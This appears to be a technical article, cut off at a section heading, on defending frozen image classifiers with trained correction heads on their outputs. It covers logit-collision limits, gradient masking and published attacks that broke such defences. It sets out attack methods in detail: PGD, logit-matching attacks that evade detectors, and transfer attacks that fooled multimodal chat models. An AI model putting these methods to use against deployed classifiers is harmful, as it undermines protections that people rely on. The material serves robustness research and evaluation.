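# Defending a frozen classifier with a trained correction head on its output

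## What is a correction head on a frozen classifier, and what should it withstand?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or emails, into classes. An attacker can often make a trained classifier choose the wrong class by changing the input very slightly. The defence with the best record is to train the classifier further on attacked inputs. A correction head is for cases where this isn't possible. It is a small trained add-on that adjusts the classifier's output scores and leaves the classifier itself (the base model) unchanged.

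Companies that buy a spam filter are in this position, because the model belongs to the vendor. In March 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a vulnerability notice about Proofpoint, an email security firm whose spam classifier wrote its scores into message headers. Anyone who collected enough headers could train a copy of the classifier, then study the copy to learn what kind of email scores well. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint argued that the risk was low, partly because it updated its spam rules every five minutes and most customers ran a second engine as well. Customers could also change their settings to keep bounce messages from carrying the scores to outsiders, or to remove the score header altogether. These measures leave the classifier itself unchanged, so a customer who wants a more robust one has to build something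 on top of it.

A classifier may have to stay frozen for other reasons. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) describes a defence for four commercial image-recognition services, run by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose models are secret. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, point to medicine, where so many separate models exist for different diseases that retraining them all is impractical. A model may also serve several tasks, so retraining it for one could worsen its performance on the others.

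### Scores, margins and attacks

For each input x, the base model f produces one raw number per class. These numbers are the logits, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. (A function called softmax turns them into probabilities.) The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest logit of any other class:

margin = f_y(x) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x)

where y is the correct class. A negative margin means an error. Here are some invented numbers for a photograph of a cat:

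| | cat | dog | truck | margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original photograph | 4.1 | 2.3 | −0.5 | 1.8 |
| after an attack | 2.6 | 3.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| after the attack, with a correction added | 3.6 | 3.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 |

The attack lowers the probability of "cat" from about 85% to 31%, and the model now predicts "dog". The correction in the last row, +1.0 for cat and −0.3 for dog, is enough to restore the right answer.

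The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input that the classifier gets wrong even though it is close to one the classifier gets right. The perturbation budget sets how close it must be. The most common budget for small images is 8/255 per pixel value. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value by up to eight steps, which people rarely notice. Other tests instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole change.

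Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after an attack within the budget. It can be far below ordinary accuracy. Wang and Diao (2023), in *Post-train Black-box Defense via Bayesian Boundary Correction*, report an undefended classifier that scored 96.2% on clean images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and 0% under a routine attack. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may succeed where the tested one failed.

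### The general form

Wang and Diao also give the formula that covers most of the designs in this field. In the letters used here it is

g(x) = f(x) + h(φ(x))

The base model f stays frozen, h is the trained head, and g is the defended classifier that users actually get. The function φ determines what the head gets to look at. There are three main choices:

- The logits, φ(x) = f(x). On CIFAR-10 that is ten numbers. A logit-only head of this kind works with any model that returns its raw scores.
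- Inner features, meaning the values in one of the base model's hidden layers. These carry more information than the logits, but a vendor's service seldom exposes them.
- The input itself, φ(x) = x, which is 3,072 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image. An input-reading head needs no access to the inside of the base model. It does put a second network in direct contact with the attacked pixels.

The "f(x) +" part is a skip connection, which adds the original logits to the head's output. If the head outputs zero, g is exactly f, including its mistakes. A designer can therefore initialize the head's last layer to zero so that training starts at the base model's accuracy. The head then has to learn only the adjustments, whereas a head without the skip connection would first have to learn to pass the logits through unchanged.

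It also makes the possible damage easy to work out. Suppose the design caps each correction at c, up or down. In the worst case the head lowers the correct class by c and raises a rival by c, so it can move any margin by at most 2c. Every input whose margin exceeds 2c therefore keeps its prediction, but the head can't repair an attacked input whose margin is below −2c. For the cat, any cap between 0.4 and 0.9 is large enough to let the head fix the attacked photograph and too small to let it change the prediction on the original. Real attacks often push the margin much further down than −0.8, and then a cap small enough to protect clean accuracy is too small to allow the repair.

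Defences of this type are fairly unusual. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, list three common approaches: training the classifier on adversarial examples, detecting and rejecting them with a separate classifier, and cleaning the input before the classifier sees it. The first of these, adversarial training, matters here because a head can borrow it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

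minimise over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part represents the attacker, who looks for the change δ that maximizes the loss L (the training penalty for wrong answers). The outer part adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce that worst-case loss. For a correction head, the inner part can still run against the whole of g, but the outer part may adjust only the weights of h. That leaves far fewer weights to adjust, and Mądry and colleagues found that networks need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. This is an early reason to doubt that a tiny head can match full adversarial training.

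### Two meanings of "black-box"

Authors in this area use "black-box" for two different things, and mixing them up is easy because the word sounds like a security property.

In one meaning, used by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, the model's owner shares nothing and the defender can only submit inputs and read outputs. The other meaning, which Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) use in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, is that the attacker sees only the output scores an ordinary user gets.

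A defence can be black-box in the first sense even when the attacker has full access to the classifier. Suppose a hospital downloads a public image model and trains a head for it using only the model's outputs, because the method needs nothing else. The attacker can download the same model and compute gradients, so the hospital gains no protection from having used only the outputs. Keeping the head secret gives limited protection, because g differs from f only by the correction, and anyone with the public weights already has a rough copy of the defended system. Conversely, a company may know every detail of its own model but sell access to it through a service that returns only a single label.

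Wang and Diao use the word even more loosely. Their method leaves the base model's weights unchanged, and in its main version the head reads only the logits. But they train the head on adversarial inputs, which they generate by following the gradient of the combined model back to the pixels. That gradient runs through the base model, so a vendor that returns only scores does not supply it.

### Attackers, from least to most informed

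The NIST (2025) taxonomy separates white-box from black-box attacks and covers transfer attacks under their own heading. Defences that change scores need slightly finer distinctions.

The transfer attacker, who knows the least about the target, builds adversarial examples on another model and hopes that they also work on the target, which they often do. Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 network had 64% robust accuracy against transfer attacks and 46% against the strongest direct ones. For undefended systems, transfer attacks are a serious threat. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran a basic attack against several public CLIP models at once, which match pictures with text. The resulting images also fooled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2, although the attackers knew neither their weights nor their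 architecture. In hundreds of attempts at two kinds of manipulation, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. These are chat systems that read images, so they differ from a ten-class classifier with a correction head, but the results show that keeping a model secret gives little protection when public models represent images in a similar way.

The next attacker is the label-only attacker, who can send inputs and see the predicted class. The score-based attacker also sees the scores. Chen and colleagues say that a useful attack takes dozens of queries with scores and thousands without them. They also say that existing score-based attacks can halve a model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 within 100 queries at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Since a correction head changes the scores this attacker uses, it can interfere with the search even where the underlying errors remain.

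A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), the only thing hidden from this attacker is the outcome of any random draws the defence makes at prediction time.

An adaptive attacker knows what the defence is and designs the attack around it, which is possible even with very limited access. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests nine defences against adaptive attackers without white-box access, and on each of two datasets seven of the nine improved accuracy by less than 25%. For a correction head, an adaptive white-box attacker will at least attack g. An evaluation that crafts its adversarial examples against f alone and then feeds them to g tests only a transfer attacker, and a head that has learned to undo attacks on f can look excellent in it.

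Even evaluators who try adaptive attacks often miss ones that work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks, and concluded that this work cannot be automated. That may be changing. In 2025, Carlini, Rando and colleagues had language-model agents try to break 51 implementations of real defences, and the best agent succeeded on 21%. The agents ran on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now long out of date, so anyone publishing a defence today should probably expect adaptive attacks to take little effort.

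### How the standard tests work, and how they mislead

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the basic white-box attack. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and then pulls back any value that has left the budget. It repeats this, typically for 20 steps or more:

x_next = Π( x_now + α · sign(∇L) )

Here α is the step size and Π projects the perturbed image back into the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

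PGD can overestimate a model's robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes this to PGD's fixed step size and its usual cross-entropy loss. Its replacement for PGD, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. APGD-CE and APGD-DLR are improved versions of PGD with different losses, FAB searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square uses only the model's scores, not its gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without randomness and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, by more than ten points in 13 cases. They recommend it as a minimum test. It is not tailored to any particular defence, so it does not replace an adaptive attack.

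The usual cause of inflated results is gradient masking, in which the defence deprives the attacker of useful gradients but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Correction heads can cause it by accident because they control the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged, so the classifier is no more robust than before. For the cat photograph, the logits become 410, 230 and −50, and the probability of "dog" falls to about e^−180, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Croce and Hein found a real model with this problem. Its robust accuracy was 79.67% under their cross-entropy attack and 40.22% under their full set of attacks. Their second loss (the DLR in APGD-DLR) avoids the problem by dividing one difference between logits by another,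 which cancels the scale. For the cat, it is −0.39 both before and after the multiplication.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partially. Where a defence had steps with no usable derivative, they ran it normally but substituted a simpler function for those steps when computing gradients. The skip connection gives attackers an obvious substitute, because they can treat h as constant and use the gradient of f.

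The same work lists signs that a defence masks gradients, such as a one-step attack beating an iterative one, a query attack beating a white-box one, or a larger budget bringing no more successes. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that some defences mask gradients without any of these signs, although many later authors had treated their absence as proof that a defence does not.

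Randomness masks gradients as well. If a defence adds fresh noise on every call, a single gradient mostly reflects that one draw. The remedy is expectation over transformation, a method developed in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) to make images that stay adversarial from different angles. At each step the attacker samples the random part many times and follows the average gradient. A correction head that adds random noise to its logits needs to be tested this way. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step against a group of randomised defences, and one defence's robust accuracy fell from the reported 52.8% to 26.3%.

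## How much can a head repair if it sees only the logits?

A logit-only head on a CIFAR-10 classifier receives only ten numbers per image. If two images produce the same ten numbers, the head gives both the same answer, regardless of its size or training. How much it can repair therefore depends on whether an attacker can make a cat photo produce the same logits as a dog photo.

### Reachable logits

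The reachable logits of an input x are all the logit vectors that the attacker can produce within the perturbation budget ε:

R(x) = { f(x + δ) : every entry of δ lies between −ε and ε }

For the cat photograph with the invented scores, R(x) contains the clean logits (4.1, 2.3, −0.5), the attacked logits (2.6, 3.4, −0.4) and any other logits the attacker can reach.

Now take a finite set of labelled examples. A deterministic head is robustly correct on all of them if it gives the right label for every vector in every example's R(x). Such a head exists exactly when examples with different labels have disjoint reachable logits. The proof has two halves:

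- Suppose a cat and a dog share a reachable vector z. The attacker can change either image so that its logits are z. The head has one answer for z, and that answer is wrong for at least one of the two images.
- Suppose no two examples with different labels share a vector. Then the head can work like a lookup table. If z belongs to some example's R(x), the head outputs that example's label. (If z belongs to several examples, they all have the same label.) For any other z it can output anything.

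The skip connection doesn't limit the head's corrections, because h(z) can equal any target vector minus z, which cancels the original logits. The head can also be continuous. Because an ordinary network is continuous, finitely many disjoint reachable sets have gaps between them, and a large enough head can switch labels inside those gaps. Training may still fail to find this head, and the result doesn't guarantee anything about images outside the set.

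A randomized head faces a similar limit. Suppose it outputs "cat" with probability p and "dog" with probability q when it receives the shared vector z. Since p + q is at most 1, its average accuracy on the two attacked images is at most 1/2, which a head that always outputs "cat" also achieves.

Randomness can help when there are more than two classes. Suppose an attacker can move any two of three images (a cat, a dog and a truck) to the same logit vector, but not all three. A deterministic head can be robustly correct on only one of the images, while a head that picks randomly between the two possible classes at each shared vector is right half the time on each. If the attacker can move all three images to the same vector, neither kind of head can average more than one-third accuracy under attack. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*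 (2023) treats the general case by recording which neighbourhoods overlap in a "conflict hypergraph" and finding the lowest possible error by linear programming.

Those neighbourhoods are sets of inputs, so the limits apply even to a classifier that reads the whole image. A head on a frozen model can have a much lower limit, since two images may have separate neighbourhoods and an attacker may still be able to perturb them to the same logits. In *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023) search for pairs of perturbed examples that collide in the deeper layers of a fixed network. Each collision limits every classifier that could be trained on top of those layers. The search can miss collisions, so the true limit may be lower than the one it finds.

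### An example with two features

Let the label y be +1 or −1, equally often. Each input has two features, x1 = 2y and x2 = 0.1y, and the base model computes a single score:

f(x) = x1 + 50 · x2

The sign of the score is the prediction. On clean inputs the score is +7 or −7, so the base model is always right. Now let the attacker change each feature by up to 0.5. The change to x1 moves the score by at most 0.5 and the change to x2 moves it by at most 25, which makes 25.5 in total. The reachable scores run from −18.5 to 32.5 for a positive example and from −32.5 to 18.5 for a negative one. Both clean scores lie in the overlap, and the attacker needs little more than half the budget on x2 to swap them:

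| | x1 | x2 | base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive example, clean | 2 | 0.1 | 7 |
| positive example, attacked | 2 | −0.18 | −7 |
| negative example, clean | −2 | −0.1 | −7 |
| negative example, attacked | −2 | 0.18 | 7 |

A head that classifies clean inputs correctly must output "positive" at 7 and "negative" at −7. It is then wrong on both attacked inputs, so its robust accuracy is 0. A deterministic head can raise its robust accuracy only by losing clean accuracy. For instance, a head that always outputs "positive" is right half the time, with or without an attack.

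The input itself still contains the answer. Under attack x1 stays above 1.5 for positive examples and below −1.5 for negative ones, so a classifier that used only the sign of x1 would never fail. The base model adds x1 to a much larger multiple of x2, and no function of the sum can separate them again. (A head that also reads the input could.)

In this example, the two score ranges separate once the budget falls below 7/51, or about 0.137, but the base model then makes no errors for the head to repair. A logit-only head is useful only when the attacked scores are wrong and the other class can't produce the same scores. Suppose instead that the base model adds 10 to every score and the budget is 0.1. Under attack, positive examples score between 11.9 and 22.1, and negative ones between −2.1 and 8.1. The base model misclassifies every clean negative example, and a head that subtracts 10 repairs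 all the errors, attacked or not.

If the classifier outputs a single score, the most obvious thing a head can repair is a badly placed threshold. With ten or a thousand logits, it has more room for repair. For example, if no dog photograph can produce the logits (2.6, 3.4, −0.4) under attack, the head can safely change the prediction from "dog" back to "cat".

### Do real networks collide?

Close to a given image, a network is roughly linear, so f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ, where the Jacobian matrix J contains the slope of every output with respect to every pixel value. To reach chosen logits on CIFAR-10, the attacker has to solve ten equations in 3,072 unknowns, which is a general reason to expect collisions. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (Salman, Shams and Liu, 2024) makes the related point that a network with more inputs than outputs must have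 directions in which the input can change without changing the output. An experiment is needed to determine whether a solution fits within the budget.

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, did the first well-known one. They took a source image and a "guide" image of a different class, and changed the source so that its values in a hidden layer came as close as possible to the guide's:

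minimise ‖φ(x′) − φ(x_guide)‖² while no pixel value changes by more than 10/255

Most of the tests used the ImageNet classifier CaffeNet and its last hidden layer, which has 4,096 values. Matching that layer also brings the logits close, because the network computes them directly from it. On average, the attack removed 88% of the distance between source and guide. In 100 random pairs, the network never gave the altered image its original class, and in 95 it gave the guide's class. The attack also worked on networks with random weights, which suggests that the architecture is partly responsible.

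More recent networks behave similarly. In *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025) attacked a vision transformer that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They changed each pixel value by at most 0.02 to move a photograph's embedding, the list of numbers that the final classification step works from, toward that of a photograph with another grade. The match was approximate, with an average cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 would mean the same direction. Accuracy still fell from 81.3% to between 5% and 6%. About 75% of the altered images took the target's grade, which is close to the most one could expect, because the model grades only 81.3% of unaltered photographs correctly.

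### Matching the logits of a defended classifier

These experiments attacked undefended networks. The closest test of a logit-only head is a detector for frozen classifiers from *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019). It needs only the differences between logits, measured on the image and on many copies with random noise. Adding noise to an attacked image tended to undo part of the attack, so the logits drifted back towards the true class. The detector flags images whose logits drift too much, and a second stage uses the drift to guess the right class.

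Roth and colleagues reported that on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the detector caught 99.1% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean ones. The second stage raised accuracy on attacked images from 2.6% to 92.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 96.2% to 96.0%. They also tried an attack that averaged its loss over 100 noisy copies. Detection dropped to 71.4% and corrected accuracy to 56.0%, which would still be a large improvement on 2.6%.

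Two groups then attacked the detector by copying logits. Tramèr and colleagues explain why the earlier attacks were easy to detect. PGD keeps optimising after the prediction has changed, so its images end up with unusually confident logits. Attacks that minimise the change to the image stop right next to the decision boundary, where noise easily reverses the prediction. Genuine images fall between these two extremes. They therefore used PGD to minimise the squared distance between the attacked image's logits and those of a genuine image from another class. The attack always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the attacked images when it used one source of noise, and 10% when it used ten, which took much more computation. Once the attack also averaged the matching objective over the noise, detection fell to 0%.

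*Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) crafted adversarial images to match a class's average logits, with one target for the image itself and another for its noisy copies. It used a different network but the same dataset and budget. The detector caught at most 2.2% of these images, even at a threshold that flagged 5% of genuine ones.

They also trained a detector that is close in form to a correction head. It was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units, and it took as input only the ten logits and their ten averages under noise. It caught nearly all images from a standard attack but at most 1.6% of those that copied logits. Retraining it on the copied logits raised detection to 62.7%, but an attack that also accounted for the new detector reduced this to 1.7%. After 25 rounds of attacking and retraining, the final detector caught 83.1% of the original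 copying attack and 2.9% of the adaptive one. It also flagged 5% of genuine images, a higher rate than for the adaptive attack.

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logit statistics cannot be used to detect adversarial examples, but they tested only one network and one small detector, with 1,000 fresh adversarial images per round. The range of logits an attacker can reach makes the general conclusion more plausible. If an attacked image of a cat has exactly the same logits as a genuine image of a dog, a detector that sees only logits must accept both or reject both.

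### Why one attack works against every head

The matching attack uses the base model and never touches the head. Suppose the attacker alters an image x so that its logits equal those of a genuine image t from another class. Then any logit-only head gives the altered image the answer it gives t, and it can be right about the altered image only if it is wrong about t. If every test image serves as a target equally often, this gives a simple limit:

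robust accuracy ≤ 1 − clean accuracy

If an attacker can give every test image the exact logits of a clean test image from another class, using each clean image once, a head with 95% clean accuracy has at most 5% robust accuracy. Retraining the head, making it larger, adding noise to its output or keeping it secret doesn't change this limit. An attacker who has the base model can prepare the images before the defender builds the head.

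A secret base model is more of an obstacle to an attacker. Sabour and colleagues found that on average 54% of the images they made for one network also fooled other networks, but usually not into the guide image's class. The copied logits apparently didn't transfer, so a head that sees only the logits might repair some of those errors.

The limit also assumes exact matches, but the experiments with small budgets produced near matches. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) show how much exactness matters in principle, using the resizing step that vision-language models apply to an image before processing it. This step uses whole-number arithmetic, so some changes to the image cancel out completely. They built pairs of images that have opposite correct answers but are bit-for-bit identical after resizing. On such a pair, any later stage, randomised or not,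 is right exactly half the time on average, however much it reasons. If the resized images differ at all, some later stage can tell them apart. These pairs involve visible edits that change the right answer, so they aren't small-budget attacks, but the same logic applies to logits.

In theory, a head could therefore separate near matches, but it would have to be very steep. Suppose the altered image matches each of the target's logits to within η, and the head's corrections change at most L times as fast as the logits. Each defended score then differs by at most (1 + L)η between the two images, and the margin by at most 2(1 + L)η. If the target's defended margin is 5 and the match is within 0.1, both images get the same answer unless L is at least 24. With a head that steep, tiny changes in genuine images could also change the scores sharply. The attacker can also keep optimising to shrink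 η, or include the head in the attack, as Hosseini and colleagues did with their retrained detectors.

Logit matching is therefore a good test for any published head of this type. It needs no gradients through the head, so gradient masking can't inflate the result. The evaluator picks target images that the defended classifier gets right, perturbs test images so that their base-model logits match the targets' logits, and counts how often the defended classifier is still correct. AutoAttack doesn't include this test, since its attacks look for any wrong answer and don't try to match a real image's logits.

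### What makes matching harder

An attacker needs a larger budget to match another image's features than to cause a wrong answer, so the head has some chance to repair errors at small budgets. Roth and colleagues needed only 2/255 to cause errors on almost every ImageNet image they attacked. In Sabour and colleagues' tests on CaffeNet, a budget of 5/255 still left 32% of the original distance to the features of the guide (the image being matched), compared with 12% at 10/255 and 5% at 25/255. The networks differ, so the numbers can't be compared exactly, but there is probably a range of budgets in which the base model fails and its logits still look unusual. A logit-only head has its best chance of repairing errors in that range.

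More classes might also help, because each one adds a logit that the attacker has to match, but this protection seems weak on large images. CaffeNet takes 154,587 input values, and attackers could match 4,096 features at once, so a thousand logits shouldn't be hard to match. Small images give the attacker fewer input values to change. On CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, Sabour and colleagues sometimes failed to match features without leaving visible traces of the guide image. But the ten logits of a CIFAR-10 classifier are far easier to match, as the attacks on Roth and colleagues' detector showed.

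How much a head can repair depends most on how the base model was trained. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tried to alter a source image so that its features matched a target image's, using two versions of the same network, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. In the standard version, small changes were consistently enough to get close to the target's features. In the adversarially trained version, they couldn't get close until they allowed changes much larger than those used in training, and with no limit the altered image started to look like the target. Tramèr and colleagues therefore expected their logit-matching attack to fail against a detector on top of a robust classifier, but they didn't test this and left it to readers to find a better attack.

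## What does a network trained to correct logits learn?

In principle, a head that sees only logits can correct any misclassified image whose logits no image of another class can produce. A trained head may learn something much narrower. In *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2019) trained such a head on ImageNet, a standard dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, and examined which logits it relied on.

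### The network and its training

The base classifiers were pre-trained VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 models. Li and colleagues ran PGD on the roughly 1.3 million training photographs, with a maximum perturbation of 16/255 and ten steps of 2/255, and saved the logits from before and after the attack. The correction head takes the 1,000 logits, passes them through a hidden layer of 10,000 units and outputs 1,000 corrected logits. During training, it received each photograph's clean logits with 30% probability and the attacked logits otherwise, and the target was always the photograph's label.

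This head has no skip connection, so its output replaces the original logits, whereas Wang and Diao's residual head adds to them. Two layers of this size have about 20 million weights, compared with about 25 million in ResNet-50. Without the hidden layer, the head recovered 41.9% of a sample of attacked images instead of 75.4%. Adding more hidden layers also made it worse on attacked images.

These are the accuracies on the 50,000 validation images, in percent:

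| base model | clean, no head | clean, with head | PGD, no head | PGD, with head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 73.5 | 69.4 | 0.04 | 67.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 73.9 | 0.0 | 72.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.5 | 72.2 | 0.01 | 88.3 |

The correction head looks like an excellent tradeoff for ResNet-50, since it lowers clean accuracy by 2.3 points but raises accuracy under PGD from zero to almost the clean level.

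### More accurate under attack than without one

The DenseNet-121 result shows that the test is flawed. With the head attached, the classifier gets 72.2% of clean images right and 88.3% of attacked ones. True robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged. Here, the attack turned a wrong answer into a right one on at least 16% of the images.

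The likely explanation is that the attack reveals the true label. PGD raises the loss on that label, so the change it makes depends on the label and can leave a trace of it in the logits. A head trained on a million such traces can learn to predict the label from them. Li and colleagues compare their result to "label leaking", in which a model trained on attacked images does better on them than on clean ones. The result surprised them because earlier work had found label leaking only with one-step attacks, and they suggested that adversarial examples might be able to help classifiers.

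The ResNet-50 numbers seem to have the same problem, although it is harder to spot. Li and colleagues also tested 1,000 images, one per class, that ResNet-50 classifies correctly without an attack. After PGD, the head recovered 75.4% of them. If that rate holds for all the images ResNet-50 gets right, they account for about 57 of the 72.4 points in the table. The other 15 points must come from images that ResNet-50 got wrong before anyone attacked them, and the head would have to be right on about 63% of those. The same calculation for clean images gives about 2%. So the head can hardly fix any of ResNet-50's ordinary mistakes, but it fixes most of them once PGD has been at work on the image. (The 1,000 images are only a sample, but sampling error can't explain a gap that large.)

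### Each head fits its own attack

If a head learns the traces of one attack, it should do badly on attacks that leave different ones. Li and colleagues trained four heads for ResNet-50, each on one attack, and tested every head on all four. MIM is a version of PGD with momentum. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack work differently, since they search for the shortest change (in Euclidean length) that causes an error. The table gives the share of the 1,000 images that each head classified correctly after the attack, in percent:

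| head trained on | tested on PGD | on MIM | on DeepFool | on Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 75.4 | 85.7 | 54.5 | 10.3 |
| MIM | 70.3 | 87.8 | 52.7 | 9.1 |
| DeepFool | 0.0 | 0.1 | 76.1 | 19.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 4.4 | 5.2 | 73.5 | 66.8 |

PGD and MIM are similar attacks, and a head trained on either works on both. The head trained on PGD recovers 54.5% of the DeepFool examples but only 10.3% of the Carlini-Wagner ones. The head trained on DeepFool recovers none of the PGD examples.

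DeepFool stops at the decision boundary, so the true class still has a high score, and a head trained on its examples can mostly correct them by raising that score slightly. PGD continues past the boundary and can push the true class so far down the ranking that a small increase won't correct the prediction.

The Carlini-Wagner head is the only one that handles both of the shortest-change attacks, but it lowers accuracy on the 1,000 clean images from 100% to 82.8%. The other three heads keep it above 96%. A defender could train one head on all four attacks, but the attacker can then use a different attack.

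### The supporting classes

Because the head is so simple, Li and colleagues could work out which logits drive its corrections. Call the base model's logit for class k z_k and the head's corrected score for class i c_i. For an attacked image with true class i, they computed

S_k = ∂c_i/∂z_k − average over all classes l of ∂c_l/∂z_k

A large S_k means that a small increase in logit k raises the corrected score of the true class relative to those of the other classes. The "supporting classes" are the ten that appeared most often when the top ten classes by S_k were listed for each of the 1,000 images.

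For PGD, the head relies mostly on the same few classes whatever the photograph shows, rather than on classes related to the true one, such as "Persian cat" for a suppressed "tabby cat". The most important is number 640, "manhole cover", which also had the strongest effect in pushing down the other scores for VGG-16 and DenseNet-121. Li and colleagues conclude that attacks leave "fingerprints" on a few fixed classes and that the head detects them. For DeepFool, the most important class for an individual image is the true class, which fits the explanation of why the DeepFool-trained head fails on PGD.

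They then lowered the logits of the supporting classes by 20 and passed the result to the head. Correction almost always failed, and the prediction was very likely to stay at the wrong class, even when the supporting classes were unrelated to both the true class and the wrong one. So the head depends on a few logits that have little to do with what is in the picture.

Li and colleagues also suggest that overlap between two attacks' supporting classes can predict whether a head will transfer, but the evidence for this is weaker. Their overlap measure, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0.97 for PGD and MIM, 0.90 for PGD and DeepFool, and 0.86 for PGD and Carlini-Wagner. It ranks the pairs correctly, but it is the same in both directions, so it can't predict that transfer between PGD and DeepFool is 54.5% one way and 0% the other.

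### An attacker who knows about the head

Li and colleagues ran all of these attacks on the base model f alone, computing the adversarial images and recording their logits before applying the head. By their own definitions, they tested a "gray-box" attacker, not a white-box one. The paper leaves open whether some attack exists that the head can't correct.

Testing this would have been easy because the head is two ordinary layers, so gradients pass through it and PGD can run on the combined model with almost no extra computation. Tramèr and colleagues recommend this test for defences that are differentiable end to end. The supporting classes suggest another attack, causing the error while holding about ten logits at normal values. Li and colleagues edited the logits directly, so they didn't show that an attacker can control them this way by changing pixels. But other attackers have matched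 thousands of inner features of an ImageNet network with a budget smaller than 16/255, and matching ten logits should be easier.

No one seems to have published an attack on Li and colleagues' combined model. The nearest evidence comes from Hosseini and colleagues, who trained a small network to detect attacked images from their CIFAR-10 logits. The network still failed against an adaptive attacker after 25 rounds of retraining. It only had to detect attacks, not correct the logits, and it handled ten classes instead of a thousand. Still, a correction head trained once on a fixed set of attacked logits is unlikely to do much better.

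### Reading the inner layers

A head can get around some of the limits on logits by reading more of the base model. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *FACM*, start from the idea that an attack mostly damages the last layer, while earlier layers still hold usable evidence for the right class. Their add-on has three parts:

- A small classifier on each inner layer. A further layer combines its scores with the base model's logits to give a corrected prediction.
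- Autoencoders, networks that rebuild the image, which use the inner classifiers' scores as hints. The base model then classifies the rebuilt image.
- A decision network that weights all these predictions. The system picks a few of them at random according to the weights (three on CIFAR-10) and averages them.

This design needs much more access to the base model than a logit-only head does. The defender has to read the inner layers at prediction time and backpropagate through the base model to train the autoencoders and the decision network.

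Yang and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the add-on. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier, with a budget of only 2/255, PGD left 11.32% accuracy when it attacked the base model alone and 0.61% when it attacked the whole system. (Elsewhere the paper gives 25.62% instead of 11.32% for what looks like the same test.) The add-on lowered clean accuracy by about 2.5 points. The argument that inner layers survive assumes that the attack targets only the final output, but an attacker who knows about the inner classifiers can target them too.

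They also attached a lighter version, without the autoencoders, to an adversarially trained classifier. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 47.2% without the add-on and 47.1% with it. Against DeepFool, the add-on raised accuracy from 0.6% to 33.7%, and Yang and colleagues emphasise gains of this kind. But an attacker can choose the method that works best, so the AutoAttack result matters more.

A later defence took the same idea further and also failed. "Ensemble everything everywhere" feeds noisy copies of the image at several resolutions into one network and combines predictions from its inner layers, using a rule called CrossMax that limits the influence of any single layer or class. The base model wasn't frozen, so the designers had more freedom than someone adding a correction head. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann et al., 2024)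 measured 62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. The attackers then replaced CrossMax with a plain average, built adversarial images against that easier model and tested them on the real one. They also averaged over the random noise, took more steps and used a different loss. Together, these changes reduced accuracy to 11%, because CrossMax and the randomness had been masking the gradients. The defence's designer found a bug in the first version of the attack that had let the changes to the images grow far beyond the budget.

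### Comparing logits before and after a clean-up

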